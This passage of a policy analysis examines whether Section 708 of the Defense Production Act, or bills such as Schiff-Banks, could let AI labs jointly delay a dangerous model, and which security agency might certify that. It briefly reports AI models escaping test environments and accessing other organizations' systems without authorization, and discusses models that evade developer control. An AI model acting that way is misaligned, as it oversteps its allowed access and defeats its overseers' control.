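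FEMA used Section 708 for a civilian emergency in 2020. It published a draft agreement on May 19 and the final text in August, as the American Hospital Association's *FEMA extends and modifies scarce PPE allocation order* reported. According to MedTech Dive, the agreement had a five-year term and created a committee chaired by FEMA. Makers and distributors of medical supplies could join, and a FEMA spokesperson said the agency would invite any relevant organization.

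The draft let participants share information about production problems and future demand, and cooperate in making, allocating and distributing supplies. The Congressional Research Service noted that the draft also covered any other activity FEMA judged necessary to address the pandemic's threat to national defense. That last category was very broad, but FEMA had to approve each act, which limited its effect.

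The committee did its detailed work under plans of action. FEMA (2020) announced the first, on protective equipment, in December. FEMA (2021) added four more the following May, including one on diagnostic test kits, and FEMA (2022) added another on coordinating healthcare supply chains.

The benefits of all this are hard to find. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) compares the government's uses of the Defense Production Act and related powers up to September 2021. Agencies placed 73 priority contracts and orders, which among other things sped up the delivery of more than 800 million N95 respirators. They also took 60 actions to expand production, which raised capacity for those respirators by over 50 million a month. For the single voluntary agreement, the report lists a plan that helped coordinate the distribution of protective equipment, but gives no quantity. Coordination is harder to count than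 respirators, so this may understate what the committee did. But the first plan came more than eight months after the president delegated the authority, too late for the severe shortages of spring 2020.

### Nuclear fuel and munitions

The Energy Department's nuclear fuel consortium began with a May 2025 order in which President Trump instructed the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies, in coordination with the Attorney General and the FTC chairman. The department wanted to reduce the country's dependence on foreign enriched uranium, as its *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* explained in August. The department issued its own rules for the consortium on August 25, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE-NE's newest fuel consortium includes defense from antitrust laws*.

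The Department of Energy's *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025) gave the public one week in November to comment on the draft agreement. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made the competition finding on December 12, and the division published it a week later in the department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025).

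The Energy Department then revised the agreement. In April 2026 Slater's acting successor, Omeed Assefi, approved the new version, which the division announced in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). He approved three plans of action on the same day, and their notice appeared alongside it in the Federal Register (2026). Each plan has its own committee:

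- The material sufficiency committee covers mining and milling, conversion and enrichment.
- The fuel utilization committee covers fabrication, recycling and reactors.
- The "human mobilization" committee covers the workforce, supply chains, and economics and finance.

The plans matter more to the companies than the agreement itself. Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes antitrust protection for actions taken under approved plans. On that reading, the members could do little protected work before April 2026. A uranium enrichment plant takes years to build, so it is too early to judge the consortium by the country's fuel output. Harm is most likely in the subcommittee on economics and finance, where a discussion of what reactors can afford to pay could easily turn into one about what fuel suppliers should charge.

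The munitions effort is at an earlier stage. President Trump's determination of June 11, published in the Federal Register (2026) six days later, authorizes the Secretary of War to seek voluntary agreements. It cites limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts that take a long time to obtain. The determination starts the process but does not approve an agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) observed that the document left unclear how agreements would go beyond the government's existing dealings with contractors.

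Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for industrial policy, told a Washington audience that agreements would let munitions suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. He wanted to bring every maker of solid rocket motors into one room and ask how the department should "approach the market". After years of too few suppliers, 10 to 12 companies now wanted to make the motors. They might also discuss the workforce, materials, electronics and the certification of new products.

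The word "collude" was careless, since Section 708 protects only conduct within approved terms, but the example still deserves some concern. The department gains suppliers when established companies explain to newcomers how to get a motor certified. However, if a dozen rivals discuss which of them should make which motor, they are close to dividing the market. An agreement could allow advice on certification and forbid discussion of who makes what, but its drafters would have to write that limit into it and an official would have to enforce it at the meetings.

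### How long approval took

The time from a public draft to approval has varied from about a month to three years.

| Agreement | Draft published | Final text or competition finding published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealift | August 17, 1994 | February 13, 1997 | 30 months |
| Tankers (current version) | November 1, 2019 | November 7, 2022 | 36 months |
| COVID-19 medical supplies | May 19, 2020 | August 2020 | 3 months |
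| Nuclear fuel (first version) | November 17, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 1 month |

The agencies followed broadly similar legal steps in each case, so urgency and political support probably explain most of the difference in speed. The Justice Department and the FTC had promised to answer COVID-19 requests within seven days. A presidential order supported the nuclear consortium. The tanker agreement had neither advantage, and more than two years passed between its public hearing and the competition finding.

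Even the fast cases took longer than the table shows, because companies had to wait for plans of action. The Energy Department announced its consortium eight months before the Justice Department approved the plans. If a defense agency learned that an AI model due for release next month could help shut down a power grid, it could not create a new agreement in time, even at the fastest of these speeds. It would need one already in place, as the military has for ships.

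### Supply, restraint and secrecy

Apart from the credit program, the agreements fall into two groups. Those on weapons and nuclear fuel were meant to raise output, while those on oil, ships and medical supplies mostly allocated what already existed.

Allocation can leave some customers with less. When a shipping company hands a vessel to the military, for example, customers who had booked space on it lose that space. Section 708 has therefore covered conduct that hurts ordinary buyers, which gives some support to using it for AI. But in each instance somebody else received the goods, whereas AI labs that delay a model may withhold it from everyone. The record of the 30 Korean War agreements is too thin to prove that none of them slowed a technology down, but a government at war had little reason to want that.

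Civilian agencies sponsored the recent agreements. The military is the main customer for the sealift and tanker agreements, but the Department of Transportation sponsors both. FEMA and the Energy Department sponsored the other two. A munitions agreement would differ, because the Department of War would certify an arrangement among its own suppliers. No intelligence agency is known to have sponsored an agreement.

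Agencies have published the terms of these agreements but kept some of the planning secret. The Federal Register printed the full texts of the sealift, tanker and pandemic agreements and the draft of the nuclear agreement. Under the sealift agreement, the government chairs arrange security measures so that carriers can see the military's plans for an emergency. The chairs can also close a meeting to the public and announce it, with their reasons, up to ten days afterwards. The tanker agreement has the same rule on closed meetings and lets officials withhold records under the FOIA exemptions for classified information and trade secrets. FEMA (2020) announced a series of pandemic meetings only after holding them.

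As far as the public record shows, none of these published texts had a classified annex that changed what the companies could do, though some of the Korean War agreements on weapons may have had secret terms. For ships, it is easy to publish the terms and keep the plans secret, because everyone knows the military needs ships in a war. An agreement to hold back AI models with a particular skill would be harder to publish, since an adversary might learn from the terms what the models can do.

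### Antitrust monitoring and the courts

The antitrust agencies' powers over these agreements are well documented, but it is unclear how often officials have attended meetings, inspected records or objected. Under the tanker agreement, officials from the Justice Department and the FTC may attend committee meetings and review any proposed action. They must warn the committee as soon as they think an action falls outside the antitrust protection. The committee's chairs can ask the Attorney General for an opinion before anyone acts. Carriers in the sealift agreement must keep their records for five years.

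The Justice Department promised in *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement* to lead continued monitoring of the nuclear consortium with the FTC and the Energy Department. Assefi also said in the announcement that he looked forward to working with the Energy Department to achieve the consortium's goals. An official can support a project and still examine it carefully, but the president had ordered the Energy Department to seek these agreements in coordination with the antitrust agencies, so refusing approval would have meant obstructing a presidential priority.

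The published competition findings do not show how closely the reviewers examined the agreements or whether anyone considered less restrictive ones. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2022), which covers the tanker agreement, restates the legal test and records that the head of the Antitrust Division considered it met. The nuclear notices do the same. None of these notices describes the market, identifies a less restrictive alternative or explains why one would fail. The December 2025 notice approved a voluntary agreement, yet the passage reporting Slater's finding quotes the test for a plan of action. The reviewers' reasoning may be in the Antitrust Division's letters or internal files.

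Courts seem to have said little, if anything, about the Section 708 defense. In 2020, Toto and colleagues found little guidance on the exception for companies that set out to violate antitrust law. They relied on a ruling about a drug patent settlement, not Section 708, to argue that the defense should also block related state-law claims. The Congressional Research Service discussed the same problem that year without citing a judgment that applied the defense. Two short briefings cannot prove that no such judgment exists, but lawyers would normally cite one if they knew of it.

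The lack of cases is weak evidence that the defense is strong, because the government is the main customer under several of these agreements and is unlikely to sue over an arrangement it sponsored. An agreement between AI labs would affect millions of private customers, and private plaintiffs have already sued four AI companies over an alleged slowdown. A certified joint delay could easily become the first serious test of the defense, and the labs would have almost no precedent for predicting how a court would rule.

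## Whether an AI safety agreement could pass the procedure

No agreement on record resembles a joint delay by AI labs, so the best way to judge how Section 708 would treat one is to work through a hypothetical example.

Government testers find that a new AI model can break into the control systems of a regional power grid without human help, and they classify the result. Four American labs expect to release similarly capable models within two months. The Department of War, as sponsoring agency, wants the four to agree that for 120 days none of them will release a model that scores above a stated level on a test of cyberattack skill. The labs may still train such models and use them internally. The department wants to give grid operators and their software suppliers time to repair the weaknesses that the model can exploit.

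That narrow purpose improves the agreement's chances. The sponsor has to certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General has to find that nothing less restrictive of competition would achieve its purpose. Both tests would be hard to apply if the purpose were simply to make AI safer.

### The definition of national defense

The threat to the grid probably brings the example within the Act's definition of national defense, which includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress added those words in 2003.

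An opponent could reply that the definition begins with "programs for" purposes such as military production, and that four companies holding back a product are not running a program. But infrastructure protection is in a separate sentence, which does not use the word "programs". The opponent could also point out that Congress has widened the definition when it wanted to cover new kinds of emergency, and has never added AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 7688 would widen it again to cover public health emergencies. This second argument is stronger, but the definition mostly lists what the government may protect and does not limit the sources of danger.

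The process also requires a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat" to the national defense. Because the finding is about conditions, the expected release of a model while foreign hackers are looking for ways into the grid would probably be enough, even though a model inside a lab does not directly threaten the grid and would cause harm only if somebody used it after release.

The Department of War has already assumed that the Act reaches AI companies. In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the department's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether the Act allowed this depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". Hegseth's threat concerned the Act's powers to compel companies, so it is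 weak support for applying the Act to a voluntary agreement to withhold a model.

Other AI dangers fit the definition less well. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, the sponsor would have to rely on homeland security or emergency preparedness. A model that could evade its developer's control, or speed up the development of its successors, might not threaten any particular infrastructure. Amodei's case for slowing down rested partly on dangers of this kind, and a sponsor would find it harder to certify an agreement about them.

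### A production law and a promise to withhold

Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase American industrial production. The Congressional Research Service notes that one of the Act's stated aims is to "maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base". Courts tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so a plaintiff could argue that Section 708 doesn't cover an agreement to supply less of something.

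The current wording favors the labs, because Congress removed the production requirement in 2009. The section's history also gives them some support. Congress prohibited the approval of voluntary credit control agreements under Section 708 after June 30, 1952, and lifted the ban in 1969, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Lenders had used such an agreement to turn down borrowers. Congress would have had little need to ban these agreements if Section 708 had covered only promises to produce more. This inference is not conclusive, because Congress rewrote the section in 1975 and the ban may show that it disliked this use of the law.

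The plaintiff could argue that the defense does not protect omissions, such as a failure to release a model. The Act's preceding section, on companies that comply with government orders, gives this argument some support. It covers "any act or failure to act", so Congress evidently knew how to mention omissions when it wanted to. But the labs' agreement itself would still be an action.

A limit on training would be harder to defend than the limit on release in the example. Attackers can use a released model, but a model still in training can damage the grid only if somebody steals it or it escapes its developer's control. The sponsor would need evidence of one of those dangers to certify that stopping the training was necessary.

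Section 708 can probably support the 120-day hold. But the labs would be the first to test this use of it, and a court that disagreed could take away their whole defense.

### Whether each lab could wait alone

The competition finding is the hardest requirement to meet, because labs have already restricted models without an agreement. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to a preview of Mythos, a model much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government also placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. In the example, officials could show each lab the classified finding separately and ask it to wait.

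These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a lab well ahead of its rivals loses relatively little from a cautious release, and neither lab kept its model from everyone. In the example, four labs are about to release comparable models. If only one lab waited, it would lose customers to the other three, and the grid would be no safer, because attackers could use whichever model came out first.

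Just Security makes a similar argument about distillation. If Chinese labs can copy any one of several comparable American models, a single lab's restrictions will not stop them. That reasoning is sound if the models are interchangeable.

The Attorney General would therefore need the labs' test results and release dates. The best evidence would be a lab's refusal to wait alone after seeing the classified finding. Officials who asked each lab separately would have to avoid passing one lab's answer to another. If each lab promised to wait on condition that the others did, a court could treat the promises as an agreement made before Section 708 protected the labs.

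Even if no lab would wait alone, a milder agreement might be enough. The labs could withhold their models from the general public but give grid operators and security companies early access. That would harm competition less than a complete ban on release and serve the purpose better, because defenders could use the models to find the weaknesses they need to repair. The hold could also end early for any lab whose safeguards passed a test. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues more generally that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, and describes several existing routes for it. An Attorney General who agreed would want to know why none of those routes would be enough.

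The length of the hold also needs a justification. Just Security cites an estimate by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that by mid-2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyberattack skill. During a hold of 120 days, or about four months, developers of open-weight models could close more than half of that gap, and perhaps nearly all of it, if they did not depend on copying the withheld models. Once attackers could download a comparable model, the hold would no longer protect the grid.

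The Attorney General could reasonably make the competition finding for a hold between labs with comparable models, if defenders had access and the end date depended on repairs. A complete ban on release for the full 120 days would be much harder to justify.

### Whether four labs are representative

Four labs cannot represent everyone who develops AI, but Section 708 allows participants to represent just a segment of their industry. If only these four can build a model above the stated level within 120 days, they make up the entire relevant segment. The law also does not require every company to join.

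The objection is that the sponsor would be defining the segment to fit the participants, because the four labs would help write the capability level that determines which companies count. The sponsor might also overlook a capable company if it relied on existing contacts. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI. Leaving out a fifth lab with a comparable model would weaken the legal case and defeat the agreement's purpose, because that lab could release its model first.

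A startup below the capability level might benefit from the hold, since it could keep selling while its larger rivals waited. But it would suffer if the labs used their meetings to design safety tests that only a large company could afford. The sponsor could reduce this risk by letting any developer that expected to reach the level join on the same terms, and by inviting smaller companies to comment on the tests. Section 708 also requires the antitrust agencies to study whether use of the section harms small businesses, but a yearly report on the results might come after a 120-day hold had ended.

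The four labs would probably be representative enough if there were an open invitation of this kind. Otherwise, a plaintiff would have a good argument that the labs had chosen their own segment.

### Whether the labs can start the process

The requirement that the government initiate the agreement could be read strictly, to mean that the idea must come from the government. A plaintiff could then use the AI companies' public requests for an exemption as evidence that they had initiated the agreement. The requirement could also be read more loosely, to mean that an official must make the threat finding and convene the companies, regardless of who first suggested the agreement.

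The looser reading is more sensible. A lab will often be the first to learn what its own model can do, and a rule that removed its protection for reporting a danger would discourage reporting. Still, each lab should report separately and leave any joint terms to the official meetings. Section 708 also lets the labs, as interested persons, petition the sponsoring agency to issue or change its rules for voluntary agreements.

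A standing agreement would give the labs more freedom. The words "initiated by the President" apply to the agreement, and the defense also covers a plan of action adopted under it. Four labs that already belonged to an approved agreement on cyberattack risks could therefore probably propose the 120-day hold themselves as a plan of action. The plan would still need both official decisions.

### The shortest lawful timetable

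An agency with rules in place could lawfully start the hold ten days after it first consulted the antitrust agencies. The official would consult the Attorney General and the FTC on day 0, publish notice of a meeting on day 3, and meet the labs on day 10 with the Attorney General's approval. The seven days' notice runs during the ten-day consultation period, so it adds no time. If the labs finish the text on day 10, the official can certify it and send it to Congress the same day, and the Attorney General can make and publish the competition finding.

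A cautious official might not announce a meeting until the Attorney General had approved the approach to industry. If that approval came on day 10, the meeting could not take place before day 17.

An agency without rules ordinarily needs 60 days to issue them, with 30 days for public comment and 30 days, required by Section 708 itself, between publication and the effective date. The consultation and the notice of the meeting can take place during that time. The Act allows an agency to skip the advance comment period for a temporary rule in "urgent and compelling circumstances". This would reduce the minimum to 30 days, since Section 708's wait before the effective date would still apply. An opponent could also object that Section 708 separately requires notice of a proposed rule.

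| Starting point | Earliest lawful start of the hold | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Standing agreement, hold added as a plan of action | Day 0 to day 10 | Whether a new plan needs a new consultation |
| Rules in place, no agreement | Day 10, or day 17 if the steps run in sequence | Ten-day consultation and seven-day notice |
| No rules, with the waiver for urgency | Day 30 | Publication of the rule before it takes effect |
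| No rules, ordinary procedure | Day 60 | Comment period, then publication |

The figure for a standing agreement is a range because it is unclear whether officials have to repeat section 708's ten-day consultation for each new plan. The section requires that consultation before an official consults industry about agreements or plans. Its seven-day notice applies to meetings that develop agreements and does not mention plans. Agency rules may require more.

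These are all legal minimums, with no time allowed for argument. Even the nuclear fuel agreement took about a month after the Energy Department published its draft. In the example, the labs expect to release their models within two months, so an agency that started without rules would probably be too late even if everyone cooperated.

The provision containing both the ordinary comment period and the waiver is among those due to expire on December 11. If Congress let it lapse, Section 708's own 30-day wait would remain, but an agency writing new rules would have to work out which general rulemaking requirements applied instead.

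Each lab can lawfully decide on its own to hold back its model while the procedure runs. But if all four do so for 30 or 60 days, the Attorney General may reasonably ask why they need an agreement. The labs could answer that a lab may be willing to wait a few weeks for a government decision, but not four more months without knowing what its rivals will do.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on July 23, 2026, would let the labs begin the hold much sooner. Companies would decide for themselves whether an agreement qualified and notify the Justice Department before acting, without needing an official to certify the agreement.

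The bill lists six risks instead of relying on the definition of national defense. They include AI that:

- could be stolen, distilled or weaponized by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially facilitates the development or use of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health
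- substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down
- improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these results
- is open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those countries.

The 120-day hold fits the list's items on cyber weapons and infrastructure. The list also covers loss of control and self-improvement, the dangers that fit Section 708 least well. Section 708 was written for production, so it is arguable whether it covers agreements to hold a model back. The bill settles that question by expressly protecting agreements to delay or limit "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation".

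Before starting a coordinated delay, companies would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no waiting period, so the four labs could begin the delay the same day they notify the division. They could also start the discussions themselves. The division could challenge the agreement in court but could not approve or refuse it in advance.

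The protection is an affirmative defense, as it is under Section 708, but the requirements differ. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving other purposes. That could be difficult, for example, for a lab whose model was behind schedule, because it would benefit commercially from a joint delay and a plaintiff would look for messages in which its managers welcomed the extra time. Congress dropped a similar good-faith requirement from Section 708 in 1991. The bill's protection would be easier to invoke than Section 708's, but possibly harder to defend in court.

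The bill would keep the ban on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts for companies that share information, but its text does not apply that limit to agreements to delay. The drafters may have feared that a joint delay could itself look like a boycott or an output restriction. Labs that used a delay to divide up customers would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but they and their opponents would have to argue about motive, and a plain prohibition would have been clearer.

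The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a delay that violated antitrust law. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies failed to prove their defense, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. Excessive harm to competition is not a separate ground for overcoming the exemption, so if the four labs honestly chose 120 days when 60 would have been enough, the Attorney General might have no way to shorten the delay. Under Section 708, the fact that 60 days would have been enough could prevent the competition finding.

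The injunction clause would also require antitrust lawyers to argue a security question. To show that the hold increased risk, they might have to prove that it was helping Chinese labs catch up. The bill gives no defense or intelligence agency a formal role in that judgment, although the Attorney General could ask one for help. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, a 2026 press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, among the groups through which companies could coordinate. Neither would certify anything, and the bill's text does not mention them.

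Google was the only major AI lab on the sponsors' list of endorsers, alongside advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute. A Just Security article by people who advised the sponsors' offices considers abuse "highly unlikely" because of the bill's safeguards. That argument is reasonable for labs that invent a danger, since they would have to prove good faith. The safeguards are weaker against labs that identify a real danger and agree to a longer delay than it requires.

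The bill has made little visible progress. At the end of July, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed the bill's introduction as the only action in the Senate, and the tracker listed the same for the House version. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing* (2026). Neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill since.

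### The Latta amendment and the defense bill

Supporters had already tried to put an exemption in the annual defense bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Two weeks later, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, who later co-led the Schiff-Banks bill in the House, offered an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

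Latta's amendment resembles the later bill but gives the antitrust agencies more power. Companies would have to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC before a coordinated delay. Either agency could remove the exemption if it determined that the companies were not acting in good faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", so an agency that thought 120 days was too long could object even if the companies were acting in good faith. The companies would therefore be less certain of keeping the exemption than under the later bill.

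The amendment's wording on delays is also narrower than that of the Schiff-Banks bill. It protects companies that exchange "information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, while the bill expressly protects entering into agreements. A plaintiff could argue that Latta's amendment lets the labs discuss the 120-day hold but not bind themselves to it. That reading would defeat much of the amendment's purpose, and a court might reject it, but the later Schiff-Banks wording avoids the problem.

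| | Section 708 | Latta amendment | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start an agreement | The government | Companies | Companies |
| Step before a delay begins | Certification and competition finding | Notice to the Attorney General and FTC | Notice to the Antitrust Division |
| Harm to competition | No less harmful way may reasonably be available | Either agency can object to unreasonable harm | No separate test |
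| Government supervision | Required for the defense | Not required | Not required |
| Time limit | Five years, renewable | None | None |
| How the government can stop it | Written termination | Agency determination or injunction | Injunction |

The fate of the amendment is unclear. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, Gold reported in September. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 7, members of Congress were still waiting for the final text, and it was not publicly known whether it would include any AI antitrust exemption. Even if Congress passed an exemption like Latta's in a defense bill, the Department of War would have no part in approving agreements.

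### What a new statute would have to change

Section 708 already lets a Senate-confirmed defense or intelligence official decide whether an agreement is necessary. To make a security agency the regular certifier of AI safety agreements, Congress would have to adapt the procedure to dangers that appear quickly and that companies may discover first. At a minimum, a new statute would need to:

- name the certifying official, and say whether that person must hold a Senate-confirmed post, which the heads of CAISI and the AI Security Center do not
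- define the covered dangers directly, including loss of control and self-improving AI
- expressly protect agreements to withhold a model or limit its training
- let companies apply for certification, as exporters can under the Export Trading Company Act, and protect supervised discussions before they apply
- allow a faster procedure after a capability finding, before anyone has damaged infrastructure
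- replace the five-year term with one of a few months, and require new evidence for each extension.

Congress could make some of these changes by amending Section 708, for example by extending the existing exception for damaged infrastructure to cover a documented capability finding. Standing rules would save the most time, and an agency can issue them under current law.

The harder choice for Congress is whether to keep the Attorney General's competition finding, which currently gives the Justice Department a veto. Under that requirement, a security agency would share the power to certify with the Attorney General. If Congress instead required only consultation with the Attorney General, the security agency could approve the 120-day hold even when antitrust staff had identified a shorter one that would work.

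Congress could try to compromise by setting a deadline for the competition finding, but it would have to decide what happened if the Attorney General missed it. If the agreement then took effect automatically, the security agency would become the sole certifier whenever antitrust staff lacked the time or evidence to object. If the application failed instead, the Attorney General could block an urgent agreement by doing nothing.

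## What evidence a defense or intelligence certifier would see

The case for a security certifier depends on what evidence it would see. In the example of the 120-day hold, the Department of War started from a classified test result that an antitrust lawyer or a rival company would not ordinarily see. But much of the evidence about AI models comes from elsewhere, and civilian officials can already read a good deal of it.

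### From a test to a decision

A capability finding usually begins inside a lab, where staff test a model during training and again before release. The lab keeps the results as a commercial secret. They are not classified, because the 2009 executive order on classification covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data may be an exception. The Energy Department reads the Atomic Energy Act as restricting such data no matter who creates it, so a lab whose model worked out part of a weapon design might hold restricted data even if it had never dealt with the government.

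The government learns of a finding when a lab reports it or lets officials test the model. Labs do both voluntarily, through two main routes. The older one goes through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. President Trump created the other on June 2, 2026, with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director consults the Commerce Department but decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

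A result from this process would probably be classified from the start, since it would be hard to report a score without revealing something about the secret tests. A lab could therefore have an unclassified finding about its model while the NSA had a classified one about the same skill. An official can classify a result only if they expect its disclosure to damage national security. The 2009 order also forbids classifying information to "restrain competition", so an official could not lawfully classify a result just to protect an AI safety agreement from challenge.

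The June order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it does not mention antitrust or send the results to anyone who could certify an agreement. In the example, the NSA would pass its finding to the Secretary of War, whose department includes the NSA. The Secretary's staff would add intelligence about hackers who might use the model. The Attorney General would then have to read the same material to make the competition finding.

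The test would cover a model from only one of the four labs that the hold would bind. To certify that the hold was necessary, the Secretary would need evidence that the other three were close to the same skill, and any of them could decline a test. The order also makes access subject to confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements. Depending on how the agencies write those requirements, the NSA might need a lab's permission before using that lab's test results to justify an agreement between the lab and its rivals.

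The 30 days of access leave a certifier little time. If testing took two weeks, about two weeks would remain before the first trusted partners received the model. That would be enough for the ten-day minimum under Section 708 if the agency had rules in place and nobody raised a problem. The general release would normally come later, which helps. Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that in July the government was negotiating voluntary standards with the labs that would set benchmarks and timelines for new models. An earlier testing date would help a certifier more than almost any change to the antitrust procedure.

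### Lab results, weapons knowledge and foreign intelligence

| Finding | Who produces it | Usual status | Who decides whether a certifier sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own test or incident report | The lab and its outside evaluators | Commercial secret | The lab |
| A test that needs secret weapons knowledge | Government weapons scientists or cyber specialists | Classified | The agency that ran the test |
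| Intelligence about foreign AI programs | Intelligence agencies | Classified, often with extra restrictions | The agency that collected it |

A security agency has little advantage with the labs' own findings, because the labs have the unreleased models, the training records and the people who built the models. The rules for intelligence agencies also treat American companies as "U.S. persons" and restrict collecting information about them, so an intelligence certifier might know more about a Chinese lab than an American one.

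This matters most for models that evade their developers' control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The public learned of these incidents from the companies, and even a certifier with access to all classified information would still have had to ask the companies what happened.

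Weapons knowledge is different because the correct answers are secret. A model's description of a nuclear device may convince a physicist but contain a mistake that only a weapons designer would notice. Testers without that knowledge could overstate the danger or miss it.

Agencies can sometimes let others benefit from such knowledge without revealing it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. It later gave the company a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology was dangerous, written so that Anthropic's staff could read it, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter. An Attorney General could use a similar summary when considering a joint delay, though the summary would be harder to check if the agency reported only that one model had passed a dangerous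 threshold.

Foreign intelligence would mainly help a certifier judge how long a delay should last, because that depends on how soon foreign labs will catch up. Some of the evidence is public. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Secret intelligence adds the most on models that a foreign lab has not released, the chips it has obtained and the plans of hackers who might use its work. Analysts are also most likely to be wrong about these subjects, so a certifier should trust an estimate of a rival's release date less than a test result.

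### Comparing the candidates

No single security agency holds all of this evidence.

| Candidate | Authority to sponsor an agreement | Technical staff | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of War | Standing delegation from 2012 | Large, spread across many laboratories and agencies | Military assessments, and NSA findings |
| NSA director | Senate-confirmed, but would need the authority passed down | Codebreakers and cyber specialists | Cyberattack tests and intercepted communications |
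| Director of National Intelligence | Arguably covered by the 2012 delegation | Analysts and coordinators, with few model testers | Intelligence from every agency |
| NNSA administrator | Senate-confirmed; the Secretary of Energy has the standing delegation | Weapons scientists at three national laboratories | Nuclear weapons data |

For the grid example, the NSA has the best evidence. But the agency works mostly on cyber and signals intelligence, so it would depend on others for evidence of a biological or nuclear danger.

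The Department of War has a firmer legal basis and wider expertise. It employs chemical and biological defense scientists and can call on the NSA without asking another department. But this wider expertise may not help much in practice, because a Secretary deciding on an agreement would read a summary of a summary, and the testers might be several offices removed from the Secretary.

The Director of National Intelligence has the widest access to intelligence, because federal law entitles the director to all national intelligence unless the president decides otherwise. The director's legal authority to sponsor an agreement is less clear. The 2012 order delegates Section 708 powers to heads of agencies that hold other powers under the order, and it names the director's office among the buyers that can guarantee loans for defense production. The delegation therefore arguably covers the director,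 but a careful lawyer would want an express one. The office also has no laboratory, so it would mostly judge tests run by others.

The Energy Department would be the natural sponsor for an agreement about a model that could help build a nuclear weapon. Its weapons laboratories have the strongest claim to knowledge that civilians lack, and the department recently took a Section 708 agreement on nuclear fuel through the whole procedure. Its scientists also know a good deal about computing and biology, but it has no special insight into foreign hackers.

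The law also limits the domestic role of intelligence agencies. The National Security Act gives the CIA no "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, would apply the same words to the Director of National Intelligence.

Certifying an agreement that companies join voluntarily is not police work, so these words probably would not forbid it. Supervising the agreement is more doubtful, because an opponent could argue that an intelligence official who inspects American companies' records is performing an internal security function. If a lab gave incomplete answers, a certifier without subpoena power could refuse or end the certification, but it could not compel the lab to hand over its test logs. The Secretaries of War and Energy would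 face fewer such objections, which is a good reason to prefer them to an intelligence agency if Congress wants a security certifier at all.

### What CAISI already sees

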